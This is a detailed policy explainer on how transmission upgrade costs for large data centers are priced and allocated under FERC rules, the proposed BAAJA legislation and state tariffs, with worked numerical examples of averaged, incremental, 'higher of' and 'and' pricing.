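A **dedicated line** serves one customer and is typically a few miles of high-voltage wire with a substation at the end. The Senate draft of Heinrich's GRID Savings Act uses FERC's term, "Direct Assignment Facility", for equipment intended for the "sole use or benefit" of one large customer. Direct assignment means charging the whole cost to that customer.

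A **network upgrade** is an addition to the shared system that the utility would not need without the new customer. Suppose a line 40 miles away would overload on hot afternoons once the data center is running, so the utility replaces its wires with heavier ones. Because electricity takes every available path, the new wires will also carry other customers' power, even though the data center's request prompted the work.

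A **regional line** meets many needs, such as expected growth in demand, reliability and access to cheaper power. A grid operator may plan one mainly to serve a cluster of data centers, but usually not to serve a single data center.

| Facility | Who pays today | Who would pay under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line | In principle the customer, but in PJM usually everyone | The data center |
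| Network upgrade | Usually all users of the utility's transmission system | The data center |
| Regional line | Each area, under the grid operator's formula | Unclear |

The PJM entry for dedicated lines is surprising because these costs are the easiest to trace. Data centers paid their own connection costs in only 5% of PJM projects, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists report that Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid* summarizes. In the other 95%, utilities put the cost into their general transmission charges. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the existing rules, which let a utility spread the cost of a high-voltage line over all its customers even if it built the line to connect one data center.

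The last column is an inference from summaries. The sponsors' phrase, "all of their associated transmission costs", plainly covers dedicated lines and network upgrades, and could include a share of regional lines. Edwards's description, "the grid upgrades needed to serve them", fits regional lines less well, because one data center rarely makes a regional line necessary. Heinrich's August draft would only have let a large customer volunteer to fund part of a regional line in return for a right to use the capacity, and did not change how regional costs are divided.

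A lot of money can therefore depend on how a utility labels a piece of equipment. If data centers must pay in full for dedicated lines but get refunds for network upgrades, a developer will want its substation to count as part of the network. The GRID Savings Act would have required a utility to support each label with its engineering study and to disclose the label and the cost to FERC and the state regulator. FERC will probably need something similar under BAAJA, because a regulator cannot check a charge without knowing which equipment it covers.

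### FERC's 1994 pricing policy

A utility can charge for an upgrade in two basic ways. Under averaged pricing, which the Zone A example used, all transmission users share the cost. Under incremental pricing, the utility charges the new customer for the upgrades its demand makes necessary. FERC's policy on choosing between them dates from 1994 and arose from a dispute unrelated to data centers.

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, recounts the dispute in an opinion article for the trade publication Utility Dive. In 1991 the owner of a new power plant wanted to send electricity to a neighboring utility over the lines of the Pennsylvania Electric Company, or Penelec. Penelec objected that it would lose capacity it was using to import cheap power for its customers. It proposed to charge the owner both a share of the cost of the existing network (the embedded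 cost) and the savings its customers would lose (the opportunity cost).

FERC refused, reasoning that the two figures were different ways of valuing the same scarce capacity, so Penelec would be charging for it twice. Penelec could charge the higher of the two or, if it chose to expand its lines, the higher of the embedded cost and the cost of the expansion.

FERC applied this approach generally in its 1994 policy. It banned what it called "and" pricing, which means charging both an embedded cost and an incremental cost "for the same service over the same facilities". According to Peskoe, the purpose was to stop utilities from overcharging power plants that competed with their own.

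The "higher of" rule sets a maximum price, and utilities can charge less. Meyer and colleagues include *mandatory* "higher of" pricing among twelve possible reforms, which implies that a utility may now average the cost of an upgrade even when the incremental price would be higher. Peskoe accuses utilities of doing this with billions of dollars of upgrades for data centers and citing the 1994 policy as justification. In the March 2026 White House pledge, the developers committed to pay for the power delivery infrastructure their projects need, but that commitment has little effect if utilities don't charge them for it.

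Utilities have some reason to prefer averaging. They earn their allowed return on an upgrade no matter which customers pay for it, and a low transmission price helps attract very large customers.

### The same data center at four prices

Suppose a transmission system costs $500 million a year and serves a peak demand of 10,000 MW, so the average charge is $50,000 per megawatt. A 1,000 MW data center connects and needs $1 billion of network upgrades. At the 12% annual rate from the earlier one-dollar example, the upgrades raise the revenue requirement by $120 million, to $620 million.

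Under averaged pricing, the utility divides $620 million by 11,000 MW and charges everyone about $56,400 per megawatt. The data center pays $56 million and existing customers pay $564 million, which is $64 million more than before. That increase is the $109 million existing customers pay toward the upgrade's yearly cost, minus the $45 million of the old system's cost that the data center takes over.

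Under incremental pricing, the data center pays the full $120 million for its upgrades and nothing for the old system. Existing customers still pay $500 million.

Under **"and" pricing**, the data center pays $120 million for its upgrades plus one-eleventh of the cost of the old system, which matches its share of the new total demand. That comes to $165 million. Existing customers pay $455 million, $45 million less than before.

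Suppose the same data center instead picks a site where the grid has spare capacity, and needs only $200 million of upgrades. The upgrades add $24 million a year to grid costs. Averaged pricing now lowers what existing customers pay, from $500 million a year to $476 million. If the utility charged the data center only for the upgrades, existing customers would again pay $500 million, and the data center would pay half as much as under averaging.

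The "higher of" rule avoids that result. It picks the incremental price for the costly upgrades and the averaged price for the cheap ones.

| Yearly payments, in millions | Existing customers, $1 billion of upgrades | Data center, $1 billion of upgrades | Existing customers, $200 million of upgrades | Data center, $200 million of upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | $564 | $56 | $476 | $48 |
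| Incremental | $500 | $120 | $500 | $24 |
| Higher of the two | $500 | $120 | $476 | $48 |
| "And" | $455 | $165 | $455 | $69 |

Averaged and incremental pricing give the same result when the upgrades add exactly $50 million a year, because the data center then pays $50,000 per megawatt either way. At 12%, that means upgrades of about $417 million. The general formula is

*break-even upgrade cost per MW = existing average charge per MW ÷ yearly cost rate*

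which gives $417,000 per megawatt here and gave $333,000 in Zone A, where the average charge was lower. As there, averaging costs existing customers money only above the break-even point.

Whether a real project falls above or below the break-even point depends mostly on location. E3 (2026), an energy consultancy, also argues that data centers can relieve pressure on rates under the right conditions. But Meyer and colleagues cite a 77% rise in the unit cost of power transformers since 2019. The average charge reflects older equipment that customers have partly paid off, while a new upgrade is bought at today's prices, so an upgrade of a given size is more likely to exceed the break-even point now than a few years ago.

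### Peskoe's case for charging for both

Under the "higher of" rule, the data center with costly upgrades pays nothing toward the 10,000 MW system it connects to and relies on. Peskoe thinks this is wrong because a data center needs both the whole existing network and the additions built for it. He thinks it should pay fully for each, which happens only under "and" pricing.

He sees two legal routes. The slower one is for FERC to amend the 1994 policy because its premise does not hold for data centers. Penelec's two charges measured the same cost in two ways, whereas a data center's two charges would cover different equipment. The reason for the policy does not apply either, because data centers are the utility's customers, not its competitors.

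The quicker route relies on a footnote in which FERC, immediately after banning "and" pricing, invited utilities to propose charging embedded costs for some lines and incremental costs for others. In 2014 it approved contracts on this model for a wind farm. The utility divided the wind farm's request into three blocks. The wind farm paid the embedded cost for the block that fitted within the existing network. For each of the other two, which needed upgrades, it paid the higher of the embedded cost and the upgrade cost.

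In the worked example, the wind farm method gives a result between the "higher of" rule and "and" pricing. Suppose the existing network has room for 400 of the data center's 1,000 MW, and the other 600 MW need the $1 billion of upgrades. With 10,400 MW sharing the old system, its average cost is about $48,000 per megawatt, so the data center pays $19 million for the 400 MW. It pays another $120 million for the 600 MW, which brings its total to $139 million, and existing customers pay $481 million. Peskoe still considers the data center's share too small, because it pays nothing for the 600 MW's use of the old network. He wants FERC to read the footnote more broadly, so that the data center would pay embedded costs for the entire network and incremental costs for every upgrade.

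That broad reading looks doubtful. In the Penelec case, FERC also compared the embedded cost with the cost of expanding the lines and allowed the utility to charge only the higher of the two. FERC evidently considered charging both to be a double charge, even where the utility would be building something new. Amending the policy would be safer, and a clear instruction from Congress would be safer still, because a statute overrides a FERC policy.

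Fairness is a harder question than Peskoe's article suggests. He is right that a data center uses the old network, but existing customers also use the new wires, and under "and" pricing they get them for free. In the costly case, the data center would pay about $165,000 per megawatt and everyone else about $45,000. One could argue that the data center should pay more because it arrives when the grid is full. But "and" pricing makes existing customers $45 million a year better off than if the data center had never come, which is more than they need to be protected.

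A strong practical advantage of "and" pricing is that the data center pays for any cost overrun in full. Existing customers pay $455 million whether the upgrades cost $200 million or $1 billion.

### Why a refunded payment is a loan

Politicians and developers often promise that data centers will pay for upgrades up front, but this protects other customers only if the utility doesn't refund the money.

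Under FERC's standard rules for new power plants, the plant's owner pays for the network upgrades before construction, and the utility returns the money, with interest, as credits against the owner's later transmission charges. The GRID Savings Act would have applied the same system to large loads and allowed FERC to adapt it.

The data center with $200 million of upgrades pays that amount at the start. Once it is running, it owes the averaged charge of $48 million a year, but its credits cover the bill. At 7.5% interest the credits last a little over five years, and after that it pays the $48 million a year in cash. As the utility refunds the $200 million, it adds the same amount to the investment that all its customers pay for, so the whole upgrade is in everyone's rates by the end of the refund. Existing customers pay what they would have paid under averaged pricing from the beginning.

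The same is true of the $1 billion upgrade, except that the credits could never repay the larger loan. Interest alone would be $75 million in the first year, more than the $56 million averaged charge. FERC's standard agreement for power plants requires full repayment within 20 years, so the utility would eventually owe the data center a large sum in cash. Existing customers would bear the same $64 million a year of extra cost as if the data center had paid nothing up front.

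The loan does have some value because the utility need not raise the money itself and other customers are partly protected if the project collapses before it opens. The GRID Savings Act draft dealt separately with collateral for that risk and specified that providing it would not change the final division of costs.

If the data center pays $1 billion for an upgrade and gets no refund, the utility has no investment of its own to recover, so existing customers do not pay for it. This is incremental pricing charged as a lump sum. PJM generally charges new power plants this way, with FERC's approval, so a rule modeled on power plants could have very different effects in different regions.

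Heinrich's August bill would have done less for households than its name suggests. It would have made large customers pay the full cost of dedicated lines, but for network upgrades it mostly specified who would lend the money. If BAAJA kept the refunds, it would leave most of the cost shift in place.

### Which price BAAJA appears to require

Several people who worked on or studied the bill have described what the charge does, and each description rules out at least one of the formulas.

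Averaged pricing fails when upgrades are costly. A data center that pays $56 million toward a yearly cost of $120 million is not paying "all of" its transmission costs, in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's phrase. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a Rhodium Group analysis (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), found that the September version bans charging other customers for data center costs. Averaging would also conflict with that ban. Refunds fail for the same reason.

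Incremental pricing alone fails when upgrades are cheap because it would lower the data center's payment, as in the Zone A example. Goggin and colleagues, however, write that utilities must charge data centers more.

The "higher of" rule and "and" pricing are both possible, but "and" pricing fits somewhat better. Evergreen Action, which supported the bill, writes that the bill makes data centers pay their full share "and then some", with the extra going to lower everyone else's bills. With $1 billion of upgrades, the "higher of" rule produces no extra, because the data center covers its own $120 million and existing customers pay the same $500 million as before. Only "and" pricing would lower their bills. However, Evergreen Action is an advocacy group, and elsewhere on the same page it says only that data centers would pay the costs they incur.

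Goggin and colleagues also call BAAJA a major shift in how federal policy prices transmission. That would be a strong phrase for a law that only made the existing "higher of" ceiling compulsory, though such a law would still change a good deal in practice. Their estimate implies that data centers would pay about 2.75 times as much as under current policy. In the worked example, $1 billion of upgrades gives a ratio of 2.1 under the "higher of" rule and 2.9 under "and" pricing. The comparison proves little, because the "higher of" rule would also give 2.9 if the upgrades cost $1.5 billion.

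BAAJA most likely forbids plain averaging for costly upgrades and either requires "and" pricing or lets FERC choose it. This reading relies on paraphrases, most of them written before the Senate vote, and a few words in the statute could overturn it. A clause requiring data centers to pay costs "in addition to" ordinary transmission charges would require "and" pricing, while one requiring them to pay "not less than" the cost of their upgrades would allow "and" pricing without requiring it.

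FERC will have a large say regardless, because even under a precise formula it would have to decide which upgrades a data center had made necessary. Camacho and Tamborrino (2026) report in *Congress notched the permitting reform win* that the Act also lets FERC override state decisions at times.

### The argument for incremental charges

Both of the likely formulas include an incremental charge, so it is worth setting out the reasoning behind one:

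1. Customers should pay the costs they cause.
2. The utility would not build the upgrade without the data center, so the data center causes its cost.
3. Under averaged pricing, other customers pay most of that cost.
4. The data center should therefore pay for the upgrade itself.

The first premise is only half of the cost causation principle, which also looks at who benefits, and most of the objections start there.

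The third premise is arithmetically correct, because existing customers pay ten-elevenths of the upgrade in the example. But they still gain overall when upgrades are cheap, so the argument is persuasive only when upgrades cost more than the break-even amount.

Pricing can also influence where a developer builds. Under averaged pricing, the data center saves only about $9 million a year by choosing the site that needs $200 million of upgrades over the one that needs $1 billion. Under incremental or "and" pricing, it saves $96 million a year, which is enough for a developer to notice. That is roughly an eighth of what it would spend on electricity if it ran nonstop and paid the average industrial price. Speed probably matters more to many developers, but a site with spare capacity is often quicker to connect as well, so both incentives tend to favor the same site.

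The second premise attracts the most criticism, because a large upgrade seldom has one cause.

An upgrade built for a data center can also serve other customers, because transmission equipment comes in standard sizes. A data center that needs 1,000 MW of new capacity may get a line that carries 1,500 MW. If it pays for the whole line, the next customer gets the other 500 MW for free. If it pays for only two-thirds, existing customers have to cover the remaining third, $40 million a year, until the next customer arrives. A sensible compromise is to charge the data center the full amount and refund part of it with payments from customers who connect later.

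The age of the existing lines also affects how much a data center should pay. About 31% of US transmission infrastructure is near or past the end of its useful life, according to figures that Meyer and colleagues cite. If the data center's $1 billion upgrade replaces a line that the utility would have rebuilt five years later anyway, the data center has caused the utility to spend the money early, which at a 7.5% return costs about $300 million in today's terms. Charging it the full $1 billion would give everyone else a free replacement. A fair charge therefore depends on what the utility would have done without the data center, and usually only the utility has a good idea of that.

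**The last data center to connect pays for a bottleneck that others helped cause.** For example, three 300 MW data centers could connect to a part of the grid with 900 MW to spare and use it all up. A fourth of the same size would then need $400 million of upgrades, or $48 million a year. All four would put the same strain on the grid, but under the "but for" test in premise 2, only the fourth counts as causing the upgrades.

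FERC's rules for power plants offer a partial answer. Under Order No. 2023, utilities study new plants in groups and divide the upgrade costs among the members according to their effect on the grid. If the four data centers applied together, each would pay $12 million a year for the upgrade. Group studies do not help when the applications are years apart, and one member's withdrawal can raise the cost for the rest.

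**Similar customers pay different prices.** In the same example, under the "higher of" rule, the first three data centers each pay about $15 million a year at $50,000 per megawatt, and the fourth pays $48 million, though they may compete for the same business. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination in transmission rates, so FERC would have to show that a difference in cost justifies the difference in price. It probably could, since the location argument depends on prices that vary from place to place.

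BAAJA also treats data centers differently from other large power users, which is harder to justify. A 300 MW steel mill that needed the same upgrade could still pay the averaged price.

Meyer and colleagues write that charging large customers more directly fits cost causation better, but invites disputes over which costs a customer caused and can miss the chance to have that customer help pay for the existing system. "And" pricing secures that contribution but doesn't resolve the disputes. These objections are weak for a dedicated line, where the customer that causes the cost also gets the benefit. They are much stronger for a regional line, which a planner may have chosen because it solves several problems together.

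### The dispute in PJM

PJM is where these arguments have real money behind them, because its territory includes Northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley". Four figures have circulated in the dispute, and they measure different things:

- $1.4 billion is the cost of one set of regional upgrades to reinforce the grid around Data Center Alley, which PJM approved as part of its 2022 regional transmission plan. The figure comes from PJM's independent market monitor, which had earlier put it at $1.2 billion.
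- Almost $12 billion is the cost of new regional transmission that PJM advanced in 2024 and 2025 and that data centers mainly drove, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents residential utility customers.
- 130 is the number of local projects that utilities began between 2022 and 2024 to connect new data centers, by the same office's count.
- More than $4.3 billion is the cost of connecting data centers that utilities passed on to customers in seven PJM states in 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

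Meyer and colleagues collect the first three figures. Maize cites the fourth in *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* and describes the spending as upgrades that serve data centers directly at transmission voltage.

The $4.3 billion is probably the capital cost of the projects. If so, customers would pay it over decades. At 12%, it would add about $520 million to transmission charges in the first year and smaller amounts in later years. The figure is also the strongest evidence of the four that other customers are paying for something they do not need. A line that runs only to a data center has no obvious benefit for anyone else, and direct assignment would be the natural way to pay for it. The figure overstates the net cost shift, though, because the data centers also pay transmission charges, and part of that money goes toward lines they did not make necessary.

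The $12 billion figure is more open to dispute. It comes from a party to a legal case, and "mainly drove" is a matter of judgment. Regional lines also benefit customers other than those who prompted them. The Energy Department estimates that faster transmission expansion could save $1.60 to $1.80 for every dollar spent. But that estimate is for well-planned lines nationwide, and lines that PJM needs in a hurry for one cluster of data centers may save less.

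In May 2026 the Maryland office filed a complaint with FERC, arguing that PJM improperly makes ratepayers pay for projects that are driven by data centers and don't benefit those ratepayers. State lawmakers backed the complaint in June (Howland 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*).

Maryland cares about lines for Virginia because PJM divides half the cost of the largest reliability lines by each area's share of demand, whoever the lines help. At 12%, the $12 billion in lines would cost $1.44 billion a year. If we assume for simplicity that PJM's formula covers all of it, $720 million would be divided by share of demand. An area with 5% of PJM's demand would then owe $36 million a year, even if it had no data centers and the lines did nothing for it. PJM would divide the other half by estimated power flows.

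On July 17, ratepayer advocates from five states told FERC that its June 2026 "show cause" order to PJM fails to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). BAAJA directly addresses that complaint, and a FERC rule under it should end the averaging of costs for dedicated lines and local upgrades for the data centers it covers.

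BAAJA may do little about the regional lines at the center of Maryland's case. If it follows Heinrich's August draft on this point, PJM's formula stays as it is, and the area in the example still owes its $36 million. FERC could change the formula by ruling for Maryland, or PJM could propose a new one. Peskoe notes that the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, is the first regional operator to consider assigning regional costs to data centers. He urges the others to follow.

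## How a federal charge would reach household bills

A data center usually buys its power from a utility, so a FERC charge would typically fall on the utility first. The utility then recovers its costs through state-approved retail rates, which mostly determine how much households save.

In the Zone A example with $600 million of upgrades, the utility pays an averaged price of $44,000 per megawatt for 8,000 MW, or $352 million a year for transmission. If FERC instead charged the utility $72 million a year for serving the data center and $40,000 per megawatt for the other 7,000 MW, the total would be the same. The utility's bill would show the data center's share of the cost, but households would gain only if the state used that information when it set retail rates.

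The total stays the same because a single utility serves the whole zone. If a cooperative served 700 of the 7,000 MW, its yearly charge would fall from $30.8 million to $28 million as soon as the new FERC rate took effect, without any decision by the state.

### Where the saving can be lost or delayed

1. **The FERC rate.** Many transmission owners update their rates every year under a formula that FERC has approved. A new kind of charge needs its own filing, which opponents can contest.
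2. **The utility's transmission bill.** A bill that lumps the data center's charge together with everything else gives the state regulator no figure to pass on.
3. **The state rate case.** A regulator that keeps dividing the utility's costs by peak demand will erase the saving. Some states adjust transmission charges every year through a rider, a separate item in the rates. Others wait for a general rate case, which often takes most of a year, and a utility can go several years without filing one.
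4. **The data center's retail bill.** A data center with a fixed-price contract may not pay the new charge until the contract ends. Until then, the utility or its other customers have to cover it.
5. **The household's retail bill.** Other costs may rise at the same time, so a household that does save money may only see its bill go up more slowly.

If FERC finishes its rule in mid-2028, new transmission rates take a year, and the state rate case then takes another, households would first benefit in mid-2030. In Zone A, that two-year delay after the rule would cost other customers $56 million.

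Meyer and colleagues raise the same problem with one of their own proposals, which would require utilities to give financial guarantees for the large loads they serve. State retail rules would determine whether utilities passed those obligations on to the large customers.

### The line in the Federal Power Act

In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate the price of power sold across state lines. No federal agency regulated it either, so Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act in 1935. The Act left the regulation of retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states.

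Three later Supreme Court decisions affect what FERC can do about data centers:

- In *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg* (1986), the Court held that a state must treat a wholesale cost approved by FERC as a real cost when it sets retail rates. The state can still choose which retail customers pay it.
- In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the Court confirmed that FERC can regulate transmission that a retail customer buys separately from its power. It also accepted FERC's decision to leave alone transmission that a utility sells in a bundle with retail power.
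- In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Court let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates, but repeated that FERC may not set retail rates.

Some state officials want federal help because state regulators can't change their state's share of transmission costs. If PJM bills a Maryland utility for lines that serve Virginia data centers, Maryland's regulator generally has to let the utility recover the money from its customers. The regulator can shift the cost from households to businesses, but only FERC can shift it to Virginia.

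The second decision points to what may be the largest gap in a federal charge. In the Southeast and much of the West, one company often owns both the power plants and the lines, and sells a data center a bundled service at a price the state sets. A FERC transmission rate may play no direct part in that price. Balch & Bingham's *FERC's Regional Path for Large-Load Integration* argues that a national rule on who pays for these customers would invite the claim that FERC was indirectly regulating retail service. The law firm has long represented southeastern utilities, which have an interest in that view. But Meyer and colleagues note that FERC itself has declined to claim general authority over transmission in bundled retail sales.

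If BAAJA does not change this practice, a charge in those regions might apply only to the transmission that cooperatives, municipal utilities and other wholesale customers buy. A data center that bought bundled service from the main utility would pay whatever the state decided.

### How far BAAJA moves the line

Congress can change the boundary between federal and state jurisdiction because it set that boundary by statute. Heinrich's August bill would have changed it explicitly by giving FERC jurisdiction over how large loads connect to the grid, including temporary and flexible connections, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section*.

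BAAJA seems to shift the boundary between federal and state authority over rates less. Lala (2026), in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*, describes a mandatory FERC rulemaking to protect ratepayers from the incremental costs of large loads. If states may then choose how to use the revenue, as Edwards reports, the bill would direct FERC's handling of transmission rates and leave retail rates to the states.

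According to Goggin and colleagues, utilities must reduce the transmission charges of other "customers", and the effect on household bills depends on what the statute means by that word. In a FERC transmission rate, the customers are mostly utilities and other power suppliers. If BAAJA uses the word in that sense, the Zone A utility could comply without lowering any household bill. If the word includes retail customers, the utility would have to reduce what households and businesses pay, and federal law would override a state formula that prevented it. That reading would probably attract more lawsuits.

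Even with a broad statute, the Constitution generally bars Congress from ordering state officials to run a federal program, though Congress can regulate utilities directly. It can also ask state regulators to consider a policy, and the Supreme Court upheld such an energy law in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). This may be why the Ratepayer Protection Floor is optional, and why a House bill described by Latitude Media would only require state commissions to consider making data centers pay their own way.

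State regulators have resisted federal control in this area before. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman and state regulator, called the Energy Department's 2025 proposal "one of the biggest federal power grabs at the expense of the states" that he had seen in 21 years, ENR reports. He expected many lawsuits. As long as FERC stays out of retail bills, his objection is weaker against BAAJA's charge, because changing a transmission price is less intrusive than taking over grid connections.

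Utilities can also propose their own rules to FERC. In October 2026, FERC approved Duke Energy Carolinas' terms for transmission service to large loads (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). Commissioner David Rosner said the terms offered "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections", but he called consumer protections "inadequate across the country" and said FERC might need to do more. Duke operates in a region without a grid operator, so the approval shows that FERC has some authority there. The approval probably has little effect on data centers that buy bundled retail service from Duke, because the states set those prices.

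### FERC's rejection of PJM's plan

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting data centers and other large loads. PJM had proposed an interim service and "bring your own new capacity" rules, under which it could cut power to large customers that had not arranged for matching new generation. FERC found that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

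The jurisdiction problem is less serious for BAAJA's charge. PJM's plan would have affected whether a retail customer received power, depending on whether there were enough power plants to supply that customer. States have traditionally controlled both retail service and generation supply. But the price that a transmission owner charges a utility is a core federal matter, so FERC could reject PJM's plan in October and write a transmission charge without contradicting itself.

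FERC would have a weaker legal case if it used its rule to specify what a utility must put on a data center's retail bill. Opponents could cite the October decision against the rule, and the outcome would depend on how clearly Congress had authorized FERC to do so.

The discrimination problem is easier to solve by statute. Under the general ban on undue discrimination, PJM had to justify treating large loads differently. Congress has now singled out data centers, and a specific instruction in a new law normally overrides an older general ban. FERC would still need good reasons for distinctions of its own, such as charging one data center much more than another.

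The decision also suggests how the commission will approach the rule. Its June orders on large loads had already left retail cost allocation to the states, so it has avoided intruding on state authority twice in four months. Lala thinks BAAJA gives FERC more legal cover for aggressive action on the grid, which is probably true for transmission planning and pricing. But the commission will likely stay cautious on retail rates unless the statute requires it to act.

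PJM proposed in November to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Filings from other grid operators covered flexible demand, rules on bringing new capacity, and cost transparency. Of these, cost transparency would help most with household bills, because it would give state regulators a figure to pass on.

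### Data center tariffs in Ohio and Oregon

Many states have started writing their own rules. Meyer and colleagues count roughly 77 approved and proposed tariffs (published prices and terms) and service rules for customers with large loads, from 60 utilities in 36 states. Many require the customer to pay for facilities that serve only that customer and to sign a contract of 10 to 20 years with a minimum monthly payment. By this count, 14 states have no such rules.

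AEP Ohio delivers power in and around Columbus, where data center demand grew so fast that the utility stopped accepting new requests in 2023. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered it to adopt a separate tariff for new data centers above 25 MW. For up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period, these data centers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford it, and they owe a fee if they leave early.

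The tariff quickly cut requests from more than 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW, according to AEP Ohio. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been duplicates that nobody would have built, but removing them still helps other customers, because the utility is less likely to build lines for data centers that never arrive.

The tariff does less to address the cost of the lines the utility does build. The minimum payment sets how many megawatts a data center pays for, at a price per megawatt set by the transmission charge. If that price is an average, other customers still bear part of the cost of expensive upgrades, even when the data center pays for all 1,000 MW. To pass a federal charge on to data centers, Ohio would also need a separate transmission price for them.

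**Oregon** addressed the price more directly. Its POWER Act requires a separate rate class for data centers and directs the regulator to set rates that reflect the cost of serving them. Data center contracts must last at least 10 years. The law applies to privately owned utilities, so it does not cover the cooperatives that serve some large data centers in eastern Oregon. The regulator has to apply it one utility at a time, so households will see the effect only as those rate cases finish.

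Ohio and Oregon would need different things from FERC. Ohio is in PJM, where utilities already pass FERC-approved transmission charges on to retail customers. A federal charge would fit into that system, though Ohio would have to direct it to data centers. Oregon has a rate class that the charge could apply to, but its large private utilities mostly sell bundled service outside any regional transmission organization, so FERC may have no separate retail transmission price to change.

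### The same charge in two states

Zone A shows how much the state's method matters. Suppose FERC sets the price of serving the data center at $72 million a year, the full cost of its upgrades, and two states receive this same charge.

The first has a data center rate class and assigns the $72 million to it. Other customers pay the remaining $280 million. Households make up half of those customers' demand, so they pay $140 million.

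The second state ignores the new breakdown and spreads the utility's full $352 million across all customer classes by peak demand. Households account for 3,500 of the 8,000 MW, so they pay $154 million, the same as before the federal charge.

| | No federal charge | Charge, with data center class | Charge, spread by peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's transmission cost per year | $352 million | $352 million | $352 million |
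| Data center pays per year | $44 million | $72 million | $44 million |
| Households pay per year | $154 million | $140 million | $154 million |
| Each household pays per month | $21.39 | $19.44 | $21.39 |
| Each household saves per year | – | $23 | $0 |

Under "and" pricing, the data center would owe $107 million because it would also pay a share of the old system. The saving per household would rise to about $52 a year in the first state and stay at zero in the second.

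A separate class would lower household bills only if the regulator also assigned it the cost that FERC has identified. If the first state created the class but still divided transmission costs by peak demand, the class would pay $44 million and households would save nothing. A state that already made the data center pay $72 million would gain nothing more from the federal charge, because its households would already have the $23 saving.

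In the second state, the main utility's households can end up slightly worse off. Suppose the cooperative with 700 MW of demand is in the zone, and the data center buys from the main utility. The federal charge saves the cooperative $2.8 million a year and adds the same amount to the main utility's bill. If the state spreads that bill by peak demand, each of the main utility's households, which the charge was supposed to protect, pays about $2 a year more than under averaged pricing.

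These results help explain why forecasts of the law's benefits disagree. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) models a prohibition on shifting the cost of data center infrastructure to other classes. It finds that this prohibition and BAAJA's other main energy provisions would together lower residential bills in at least 46 states in 2035. That finding assumes that the data center charge would work in every state as it does in the first state. In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, Cha and Kircher (2026) told congressional staff to expect little or no benefit. Their forecast is right for the second state but too pessimistic for the first, though the $23 a year there is only a little over 1% of an average household's electricity bill.

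### How a state could return the money

A state without a data center class could still make the data center pay the missing $28 million through a surcharge. It would then have to decide how to return the money to other customers.

A **bill credit** is the easiest method for households to see. If the state gave households half the money, or $14 million, each would get $23 a year. If it gave that amount only to the poorest quarter of households, each of them would get $93. A regulator may be able to approve a credit without waiting for a full rate case, but a later regulator can end it just as easily or use the money for something else.

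The state could instead **lower the revenue requirement** by subtracting the $28 million before it divides the utility's costs. This needs no new payment system. But if the data center shares in the reduction, it gets back an eighth of its own surcharge, or $3.5 million, and each household saves about $20 a year instead of $23. The regulator can avoid this by excluding the data center from the reduction.

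A separate rate class keeps the $72 million out of other customers' rates from the start, so there is nothing to refund. It is probably the most durable method, because the division of costs becomes part of the utility's ordinary rates, and changing it would normally require another rate case. It is also the slowest to set up. The regulator has to define the class, study the cost of serving it, and settle disputes over which upgrades belong to it.

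A state could combine these methods by starting with a credit and replacing it with a rate class at the next rate case. Households would then get the $23 one or two years sooner, as long as the data center was already paying the surcharge.

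## Who pays when a data center is cancelled or uses less power than planned

The examples so far assumed that data centers open on time and use as much power as planned, but some will not. A utility has to start building before the data center opens, based on a forecast, and customers then pay for the equipment over about 40 years. If the data center opens late, turns out smaller or never opens, the revenue requirement stays the same and the utility divides it among fewer megawatts. The cost of equipment that its intended customer does not use is called a stranded cost, and other customers usually pay it.

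The forecasts are large and change quickly. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, including 30,000 MW from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Commonwealth Edison, which serves Chicago, recently told PJM to expect an extra 11,000 MW by 2040, 6,000 MW more than it had said a year earlier. AES Ohio expects new load to nearly triple its peak by 2032, so its existing customers could not easily absorb the costs if that forecast proved much too high.

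Some of this demand will never materialize. A group of corporate power buyers told FERC that developers file several requests for one project to compare prices and dates, and that some withdraw late. Developers also cancelled at least 25 data centers in 2025 because of local opposition, more than four times as many as in 2024, according to a Heatmap Pro count cited by PYMNTS. Those projects totaled at least 4,700 MW. Utilities had probably built little for most of them, so the count is a poor measure of stranded costs.

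### A 1,000 MW upgrade for a 400 MW site

The $1 billion upgrade in the earlier pricing example costs $120 million a year and was built for a 1,000 MW data center. Suppose the data center is meant to cover the full cost by paying $120,000 a year for each megawatt it uses. If it uses only 400 MW, it pays $48 million a year, and other customers pay the remaining $72 million. If those customers were in Zone A, where 600,000 households cover half of such costs, each household would pay an extra $60 a year.

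A minimum payment changes the calculation:

*yearly payment = price per MW × the larger of (MW used) and (minimum share × MW requested)*

With an 80% minimum, the data center pays for 800 MW even though it uses 400. That recovers $96 million and leaves $24 million for others to pay, or $20 a year for each Zone A household.

| Data center uses | Others pay, no minimum | Others pay, 80% minimum |
|---|---|---|
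| 1,000 MW | $0 | $0 |
| 900 MW | $12 million | $12 million |
| 400 MW | $72 million | $24 million |
| Nothing | $120 million | $24 million, if the utility can collect |

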